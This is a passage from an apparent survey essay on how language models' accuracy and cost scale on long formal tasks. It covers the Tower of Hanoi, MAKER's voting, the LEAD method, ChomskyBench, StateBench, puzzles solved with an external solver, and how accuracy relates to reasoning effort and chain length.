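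Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a mechanism. On repetitive tasks, attention should pick out a few tokens and ignore the rest, but in practice it is slightly off. These small deviations add up over the length of the text, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

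1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If r is such that half of the solutions are right at 100 moves, the formula compares with independent errors as follows:

| Moves | Independent errors | Accumulating noise, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays high for longer and then drops faster than it does with independent errors. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using 200,000 prompts in total. Their version of the Tower of Hanoi always had ten disks with randomly assigned labels, and the model had to write the first c moves using the binary rule. The formula fitted the results well, while the formula for independent errors fitted poorly. Since the prompt supplied the rule, they argue that the collapse comes from accumulated noise rather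 than a failure of reasoning.

A good fit is only indirect evidence about what happens inside a model. A version of the formula with uncorrelated deviations fitted about as well, so the data do not show how the noise accumulates. The formula also did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. It fitted again when the prompt prescribed one method.

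The theory also suggests that labeling tokens could reduce errors by making it easier for attention to find the right ones. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers as polynomials, in which the power of x marks each digit's place. Flash did better this way than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The labels work much like the signposts that Kraus and colleagues used to help small transformers handle longer inputs.

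### Newer models

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested reasoning models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, one of which was the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but often fell by more than 50% beyond a threshold that differed by puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

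Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually as puzzles get longer, so an abrupt collapse suggests pattern matching. Their own calculation contradicts this for the Tower of Hanoi. They estimate the chance of success as roughly pᴸ, where p is the chance of getting each move right and L is the number of moves. The shortest solution with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so accuracy would collapse abruptly as disks are added even if the model applied the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate.

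The most plausible explanation for the Tower of Hanoi results is that the models know a procedure for solving the puzzle but execute it unreliably. Neither side's original explanation is adequate, because output limits do not explain wrong moves at eight disks, and the collapse does not show that the models lack a procedure. It remains unclear why their chains of thought get shorter near the collapse. Stronger models should solve larger puzzles, but as long as errors compound, even large gains in reliability will let them solve puzzles with only a few more disks.

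### Which part of the execution fails?

To carry out a procedure, a model must find the next instruction, apply it and keep track of the result. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) separated these steps with a version of the S5 shuffling task, written as a Python program that repeatedly reassigns five variables. The main model had learned to simulate programs by writing each command and then the values of all variables.

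The simulator's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 commands, and GPT-5's accuracy also fell as the programs got longer. But most of the simulator's mistakes began when it copied the next command incorrectly, for instance writing "a, b, c = c, a, b" where the program had "a, b, c = b, a, c". When Rahmani supplied the correct command at every step, the model still got the final values right 90% of the time after 128 commands. If errors are independent, that is about 99.92% accuracy per step. So the model could track the state well but often lost its place in the program.

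Models make different kinds of mistakes on different puzzles. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the optimal strategy for two of Apple's puzzles and asked for both the next move and the resulting position. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini mostly went wrong in choosing the move. On Checker Jumping, it usually chose the right move but wrote down the wrong position, often dropping one checker from a long row of the same colour. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that the notation causes these errors, because all red checkers look the same, whereas each disk has its own number. They suggest numbering the checkers too, but did not test this.

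They also compared three ways of running the models. A model could write the whole solution in one response, work in several stretches with a fresh context for each, or make one move per call and see only the current position. Making one move per call generally worked best, although GPT-5.2 did better with longer stretches on the larger Checker Jumping puzzles. Fresh contexts alone were usually not enough, because the model could still accumulate errors within a stretch.

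### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by asking a language model for one move per call. Their system, MAKER, gives each call the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, returns one move and the new position without long reasoning, and the software passes both to the next call.

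For each move, the software draws answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. Suppose the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative. Every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has a mirror image in which the wrong one wins, with right and wrong votes swapped. The winning sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The right move therefore wins with probability

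1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

At 99.9% accuracy per answer, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right without voting is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong decision about a thousand times less likely, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, s, and the total number of calls grows as s·ln s.

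Voting works this well only if different answers to the same step rarely share a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. Some shared mistakes occurred in the full run, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The software therefore discarded answers longer than 750 tokens and any in the wrong format, which reduced shared mistakes. With k = 3, MAKER solved the whole puzzle without an error.

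MAKER shows that execution errors need not limit the length of task that can be completed, but it does not show that a model can solve the puzzle unaided. The prompt contains the strategy, and software passes the position from one call to the next, counts the votes and filters the answers.

### Steps that voting cannot fix

Per-step voting fails when a wrong answer is the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move of the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks. On Checker Jumping, the model was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. GPT-5.2 also had such hard moves with 15 checkers per side. A system that sees only the current position cannot later undo a mistake on such a move.

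Different models largely found different steps hard, so the hard steps do not seem to be inherent in the puzzle. Where the model starts also matters. With 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, and every time when it started two moves earlier and reached the move on its own.

LEAD, the method Pushkin and Abbé propose, makes use of this. It first collects several independent predictions for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, from both the current position and the previous one. The software discards predictions that contradict the move already made and takes votes until one candidate leads by three. With 13 checkers per side, or 195 moves, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles this way. Calls that predicted one move at a time failed beyond 11 checkers per side, even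 with voting. LEAD still accepts a wrong move if all the initial predictions agree on it. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers per side, Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial predictions to 70, and the model then solved 80% of puzzles.

### The cost of reliability

The estimated number of tokens per Checker Jumping solution rises steeply with the amount of checking:

| Method | o4-mini, 195 moves | GPT-5.2, 323 moves |
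|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 0.46 million | 0.59 million |
| One call per move, with voting | 1.5 million | 2.1 million |
| LEAD | 7.0 million | 43.5 million |

A bare list of 195 moves would take about 2,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, so LEAD uses roughly 3,500 times as many. MAKER needed at least three answers per move for the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, or more than 3.1 million in total. The answers for one move can be generated in parallel, but the moves must be worked out in order.

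Asking for more moves per call raises the total cost, because voting then requires several answers to agree on a whole sequence of moves. At 99% accuracy per move, Meyerson and colleagues' formula gives a total cost about 2.7 times as high with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as high with 1,000.

A cheap model can be the better choice for such a system. Meyerson and colleagues found that o3-mini made the fewest errors per move of the models they compared, but GPT-4.1-mini would complete the task for much less money. The task takes over a million calls, so even a model that never made a mistake would have cost more if its price per token was high enough.

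## How do accuracy and cost change as formal tasks grow?

Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi falls steeply as disks are added. Researchers have looked for similar declines on many other formal tasks that can be made larger. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChomskyBench, a benchmark of 115 such tasks sorted by the kind of machine each one requires.

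### ChomskyBench

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky described a hierarchy of formal languages, and each of its four levels corresponds to a type of machine. Finite automata recognise the regular languages, such as the strings with an even number of ones. Pushdown automata add a stack, which can hold any number of symbols but lets the machine read only the newest. They recognise the context-free languages, such as n a's followed by n b's, for which the machine stores every a and removes one for each b. Context-sensitive languages, such as n a's, then n b's, then n c's, can require a linear-bounded automaton, which is a Turing machine limited to the part of the tape that held the input. Turing machines without this limit recognise the recursively enumerable languages, though they may run forever on strings outside the language.

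ChomskyBench has 24 regular tasks, 44 context-free, 27 context-sensitive and 20 recursively enumerable. Of the context-free tasks, 29 are for deterministic machines and 15 are for nondeterministic ones, which sometimes have to guess, for instance where the middle of a palindrome is. In some tasks, the model must decide whether a string belongs to a language or produce a new string that does. In others, it is given a machine's rules and must report details of the machine's run, such as the number of steps and the final state. An answer counts only if every part is right.

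Dong and colleagues tested 12 models, most of them from 2025. These are the accuracies of six:

| Model | Regular | Context-free, deterministic | Context-free, other | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.333 | 0.207 | 0.286 | 0.250 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.417 | 0.207 | 0.190 | 0.143 | 0.130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.333 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.071 | 0.130 |
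| GPT-5 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.214 | 0.217 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.250 | 0.103 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.058 | 0.183 | 0.219 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

Accuracy falls much less consistently from level to level in Dong and colleagues' results than they describe. They report a strict decline, with a sharp drop between context-free and context-sensitive languages, but o3 did worst on deterministic context-free tasks, GPT-5 was three times as accurate on Turing machines as on those tasks, and DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on the regular tasks, which should be the easiest. Each level also has so few tasks that a single one changes the accuracy by three to seven percentage points.

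A more basic problem with reading these scores as a test of the hierarchy is that its levels classify infinite languages, and any finite set of strings is regular. If all the strings in a test have at most 20 symbols, a large enough finite automaton can recognise the right ones, whatever level the full language belongs to. Difficulty also depends on the number of steps, so a Turing machine that halts after five steps is easier to simulate than a finite automaton that reads 500 symbols. The levels don't match how hard a task is in a single pass either. Checking for n a's, then n b's, then n c's is a context-sensitive task, but it only takes counting, which is in TC0. Tracking A5 shuffles is a regular task, which is a lower level, but it is probably outside TC0.

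Accuracy on the benchmark fell sharply for all the models as the input strings got longer. Dong and colleagues argue that string length alone does not explain the lower accuracy at higher levels, because the lengths overlap between levels and accuracy fell more between levels than with length inside a level.

At least one task has no single right answer. The model is given the rules of a linear-bounded automaton for even-length palindromes and must work out how many steps the machine takes on "abba". In one state, when the machine reads an a, the rules let it either keep moving right or mark the letter and turn back. These choices lead to different step counts, and the checking program picks between them using context that the rules do not mention. A model can therefore follow the rules and still be marked wrong. It is unclear how many other tasks have this flaw.

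To find out why models fail, the researchers had DeepSeek V3.1 rate wrong answers from seven models on a scale of 1 to 5. Average scores ranged from 3.65 to 4.38 for understanding the terminology, but from 2.96 to 3.98 for applying the rules. These ratings are weak evidence because DeepSeek V3.1 was one of the seven models, but they fit the Tower of Hanoi finding that models often have the right procedure and execute it unreliably.

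### More samples or longer reasoning

Dong and colleagues also drew up to 32 answers per task from DeepSeek V3.1 in its ordinary mode. They counted a task as solved if at least one of N answers was right, which is what a perfect checker would achieve:

| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.125 | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.286 | 0.340 | 0.391 |

Each doubling of N, the number of sampled answers, added about 0.05 to accuracy, or roughly six more tasks. At N = 32, accuracy was 0.444 on context-sensitive tasks, 0.304 on recursively enumerable tasks, and again lowest on regular tasks, at 0.136. Without a checker, a majority vote over the 32 answers scored 0.174, slightly less than two samples with a perfect checker.

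If the trend continued at 0.05 per doubling, going from 0.391 to 0.99 would take about 12 more doublings, or 32 × 2¹² = 131,072 samples per task. At the measured average of 0.053 per doubling, it would take 11.3 doublings, or about 78,000 samples, so the estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the slope.

The line may not stay straight. When N doubles, the newly solved tasks are mostly those on which the model succeeds about once in N attempts. Accuracy therefore keeps rising at the same rate only if there are similar numbers of tasks at ever lower success rates. About 70 of the 115 tasks had no right answer among the 32 samples, which is compatible with any success rate from zero to about 9% on each task. If the rate is zero on more than one of them, for instance because the answer key is wrong, accuracy will not reach 0.99 with any number of samples.

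Instead of drawing more samples, a model can reason for longer. In its thinking mode, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 0.139 with one answer per task, a gain of less than two tasks over its ordinary mode. Accuracy rose from 0.058 to 0.208 on regular tasks but fell on every other level, including from 0.091 to 0.036 on context-sensitive tasks. Dong and colleagues call longer reasoning the more efficient method because they say matching it takes at least four samples. Their own results contradict this, since two samples with a perfect checker already scored 0.178. The comparison also needs token counts, because an answer in thinking mode usually uses far more tokens than an ordinary one.

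Dong and colleagues conclude from the steady gains that models face "a severe efficiency barrier rather than an absolute capability limit". Chain-of-thought theory supports the claim that there is no absolute limit, since some transformer can simulate any Turing machine if its chain is long enough. The sampling experiment adds little support. DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes solves tasks it usually fails, but 32 samples are too few to show where the gains end. For many of these tasks, a perfect checker is itself a program that simulates the machine, so anyone who has it already has the answer. The experiment also kept the tasks fixed while the number of samples grew. For long runs, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially, and the distinction between an efficiency barrier and a capability limit then makes no practical difference.

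### The same work done by a program

Ordinary programs solved each ChomskyBench task in under a millisecond, without errors. The models' average times ranged from about 10 seconds (GPT-4o on deterministic context-free tasks) to almost six minutes (Kimi K2 on context-sensitive tasks). The models were therefore roughly 10,000 to 350,000 times slower.

These ratios are rough. The times depend on the providers' hardware and how busy it was, and someone had to write the programs first, while the models worked directly from a description. A ratio measured on small tasks also does not show how the gap changes with task size. In theory the gap should widen, because a program's work grows in proportion to the number of machine steps, while a model's attention comparisons grow with the square of that number.

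Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, measured the cost in money. They generated 116 random Turing machines that halt after 8 to 128 transitions and had four models simulate them one transition per call, following a written seven-step procedure. Each run ended at the first mistake. Accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 transitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but fewer than a quarter of its runs on machines that take at least 60 transitions were still correct at transition 60. This corresponds to about 97.7% accuracy per transition if errors are independent.

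An average run with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.71, for a computation that a laptop finishes almost instantly. Most of the tokens came from resending the whole conversation with every call. When Lima and colleagues sent only the current tape, the average cost fell to $0.61, but accuracy fell too. This is surprising because the current tape contains everything the next transition depends on, and because a fresh context for each move generally worked best on the Tower of Hanoi. They suggest that the earlier steps served as worked examples, which their prompt otherwise lacked. They used the models' default settings, so the results do not show what more reasoning effort would achieve.

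### Newer models and longer inputs

Scores from 2025 go out of date quickly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on logical proofs of increasing size. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40% on the longest problems, while Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect. In *SAT-RL* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 72% and 73% at all three difficulty levels of a puzzle collection, and GPT-5.6 Luna declined only from 78% to 67%.

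Stronger models still fail when the input is long enough. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, in which a model reads up to 64,000 updates to a set of variables and gives their final values. In the first of its four tasks, variables keep their initial values. In the second, they can receive new values. In the third, they can also increase by a given amount (modulo some number), and in the fourth, they can also swap values with one another. The generator derives the first three tasks, which are easier, from the fourth, so all four have the same number of variables and updates. StateBench therefore controls for size much better than ChomskyBench does.

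Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well on the first two kinds. On increments and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input, or very roughly several hundred to several thousand updates.

The limits of a single pass do not explain this pattern. The paper proves that a log-precision transformer can handle increments in one pass at every length, while swaps among five or more variables are outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ. Yet the models failed on both tasks, and both are highly sensitive. In the median problem with increments or swaps, at about three quarters of the steps, changing a value would affect the result, compared with 8% in the two easier kinds. An error stays in a running sum but disappears when the value is overwritten.

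The relationship between accuracy and task size depends on how size is measured. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy on multiplication depends strongly on the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. For two d-digit numbers without zeros, this product is 2d × 2d = 4d². Doubling the length of both numbers therefore quadruples the product, as well as the work in the schoolbook method.

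*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) explains that scores on satisfiability tests can be misleading because formulas with few clauses per variable almost always have a solution. A model that always answers "satisfiable" scores well on these formulas, then much worse near the clause-to-variable ratio where formulas are hardest, even though its behaviour has not changed. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) therefore also requires the model to write down an assignment that works.

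Models make some errors even on very small tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on elementary questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly in a single attempt. With four attempts at each variant, the chance that all 16 answers were right averaged 85.8%. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 3%, that chance would be only 61%, so the mistakes must be concentrated on particular questions. However, most of the mistakes involved images, and the questions do not increase in size, so the test provides little evidence about long computations.

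### Logic grid puzzles with and without a solver

Logic grid puzzles generalise Einstein's puzzles about houses and their owners to N houses with M properties each. There are (N!)ᴹ ways to fill in the grid, so the search space grows very quickly. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) compared models that solve such puzzles alone with models that translate the clues into calls to a conventional solver. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, so if the solver finds none or more than one, the translation must be wrong and the model tries again.

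These are the results for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI:

| Possible grids | Token limit per answer | Model alone | Model with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10³ | 4,096 | 90.9% | 99.7% |
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 4,096 | 61.1% | 98.6% |
| 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 4,096 | 13.5% | 92.5% |
| 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁸ | 4,096 | 0% | 33.5% |
| 10¹⁸ to 10³⁰ | 30,720 | 0% | 94.2% |
| 10³⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | 30,720 | 0% | 70.6% |

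The model with the solver did far better on puzzles with more than 10¹⁸ grids than on the next smaller ones, which can only be an effect of the higher token limit. Token limits must also have hurt the model working alone. On the two largest sizes, it ran out of tokens every time before giving a solution. Its scores of zero therefore show that 30,720 tokens were too few for this model. A stronger model might need fewer tokens or make good use of a higher limit. OpenAI's o3-mini, working alone at high effort, solves 91.7% of the puzzles in the four smaller groups.

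The thinking version of Qwen3-30B did much worse than the ordinary version on the smaller puzzles (35.5% against 70.9%), probably because it reached the limit before finishing. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest instead that long reasoning confused it, but with the solver and the higher limit, it did better than the ordinary version on the largest puzzles (60.3% against 46.8%).

With the solver, the time the language model needed rose only about tenfold from the smallest puzzles to the largest. The model has to translate each clue once, and the number of clues grows slowly compared with the number of grids.

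### What more reasoning effort buys

Many commercial models let users set the reasoning effort. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied this setting for GPT-5.4 on an ordering task. The model reads n − 1 shuffled statements, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", that order n people in a line, and says which of the two people at the ends is in front. A second version of each problem rephrases some statements in reverse, such as "Bob is behind Amy", and reshuffles the statements without changing the answer.

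| Effort | Accuracy, n from 4 to 1,024 | Mean reasoning tokens | Accuracy, n = 2,048 | Mean reasoning tokens | Accuracy, n = 2,048, reworded | Mean reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 0 | 67.0% | 0 | 67.5% | 0 |
| Low | 97.7% | 1,014 | 64.5% | 3,623 | 53.0% | 910 |
| Medium | 99.4% | 1,641 | 85.0% | 10,230 | 61.5% | 7,412 |
| High | 99.9% | 2,052 | 94.0% | 15,130 | 65.0% | 16,641 |

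On the smaller problems, the first thousand or so tokens produced most of the gain in accuracy, and a second thousand added two percentage points. At n = 2,048, accuracy reached 94% with about 15,000 tokens on the problems in their original wording, but 65% with the same effort on the reworded problems. Guessing gives 50%. Jiang and Zhai point out that the problems at this size also differ in presentation, so length may not be the only cause.

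The ordering task does not require a long chain of inferences. Each person at an end of the line appears in only one statement, and that statement is enough to identify which end it is. The failures may therefore come from trouble finding the right statement in a long text rather than from faulty logic. They still show that returns can be uneven on a task that seems trivial.

On harder puzzles, accuracy starts to improve only at higher reasoning effort, and the gains take more computation. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tests models on 300 grid puzzles of the kind found in puzzle magazines. GPT-5.2 solved one puzzle without reasoning, 28 at medium effort and 81 at its highest effort setting. But 35% of requests at the highest setting failed before the model returned an answer, because of timeouts and similar errors. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), by contrast, most of GPT-5.5's improvement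 on mazes shown as images came at low effort. It solved 15 mazes without reasoning, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium.

On some tasks, answers can only be ranked as better or worse. *The Endless Exam* (2026) has models construct mathematical objects, such as large networks in which every node has at most three connections, and compares their quality with a reference. On 25 smaller problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.87 times the reference at medium effort, 1.01 at high and 1.06 at the highest setting. How much quality fell at larger sizes depended on the task. For one kind of object, the model could build good large solutions by multiplying small ones together. Its networks, however, remained valid but fell further behind the reference as they grew.

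### Chains that are too long or too short

More tokens can also lower accuracy. On ten tasks in logic and state tracking, *Critical Thinking* (2025) found a "critical length" at which accuracy peaks. Wu and colleagues, cited in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), attribute such a peak to errors that accumulate over the steps of a chain, and find that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a theoretical model.

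The cup example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has to combine 64 shuffles. If it handles one per step with 99.5% accuracy, it gets the whole chain right 73% of the time. If it handles two per step with 99.3% accuracy, it needs only 32 steps and gets the chain right 80% of the time. With eight per step and 90% accuracy, it gets the chain right only 43% of the time. A stronger model could take larger steps reliably, so its best chain would be shorter.

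It is harder to show that length itself causes failures, because difficult questions lead to both long chains and wrong answers. This alone may explain the negative correlations between reasoning time and success in ChomskyBench. Comparing several chains for the same question holds difficulty constant. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, choosing the shortest chain raised accuracy on mathematics by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average over a random choice, and choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points. Even then, a chain may be long because the model made a mistake early and used many tokens trying to recover.

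*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) tested this possibility by editing the chains. Across ten reasoning models, the share of a chain's steps that belonged to abandoned attempts predicted errors better than the chain's length did. When the researchers removed the abandoned attempts, accuracy improved significantly. Dead ends therefore seem to cause errors even after the model abandons them. But the experiment used mathematics and science questions, and the result may not extend to search tasks such as Sudoku, where exploring dead ends is part of the procedure.

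Models do not reliably use tokens in proportion to difficulty. GPT-5.2's reasoning grew about linearly with the input in the experiments of Tomlinson and colleagues, but the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested wrote less as the puzzles became too hard for them. GPT-5.4 did something similar at low effort on the largest ordering problems, using 3,623 tokens on the original wording but only 910 on the reworded version, where it did no better than chance. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes reasoning models that write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, for almost no gain.

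For strong models on hard problems, stopping too early may be a bigger risk than reasoning too long. *HyperLogic* (2026) tested seven models on difficult logic problems in Chinese. Across models, longer reasoning was not associated with higher accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were the most accurate, and their median reasoning chains were less than half as long as GLM-5.3's. But on the hardest third of the problems, Claude Opus 5's correct answers had a median of 73,400 reasoning tokens, compared with 9,500 for its wrong answers.
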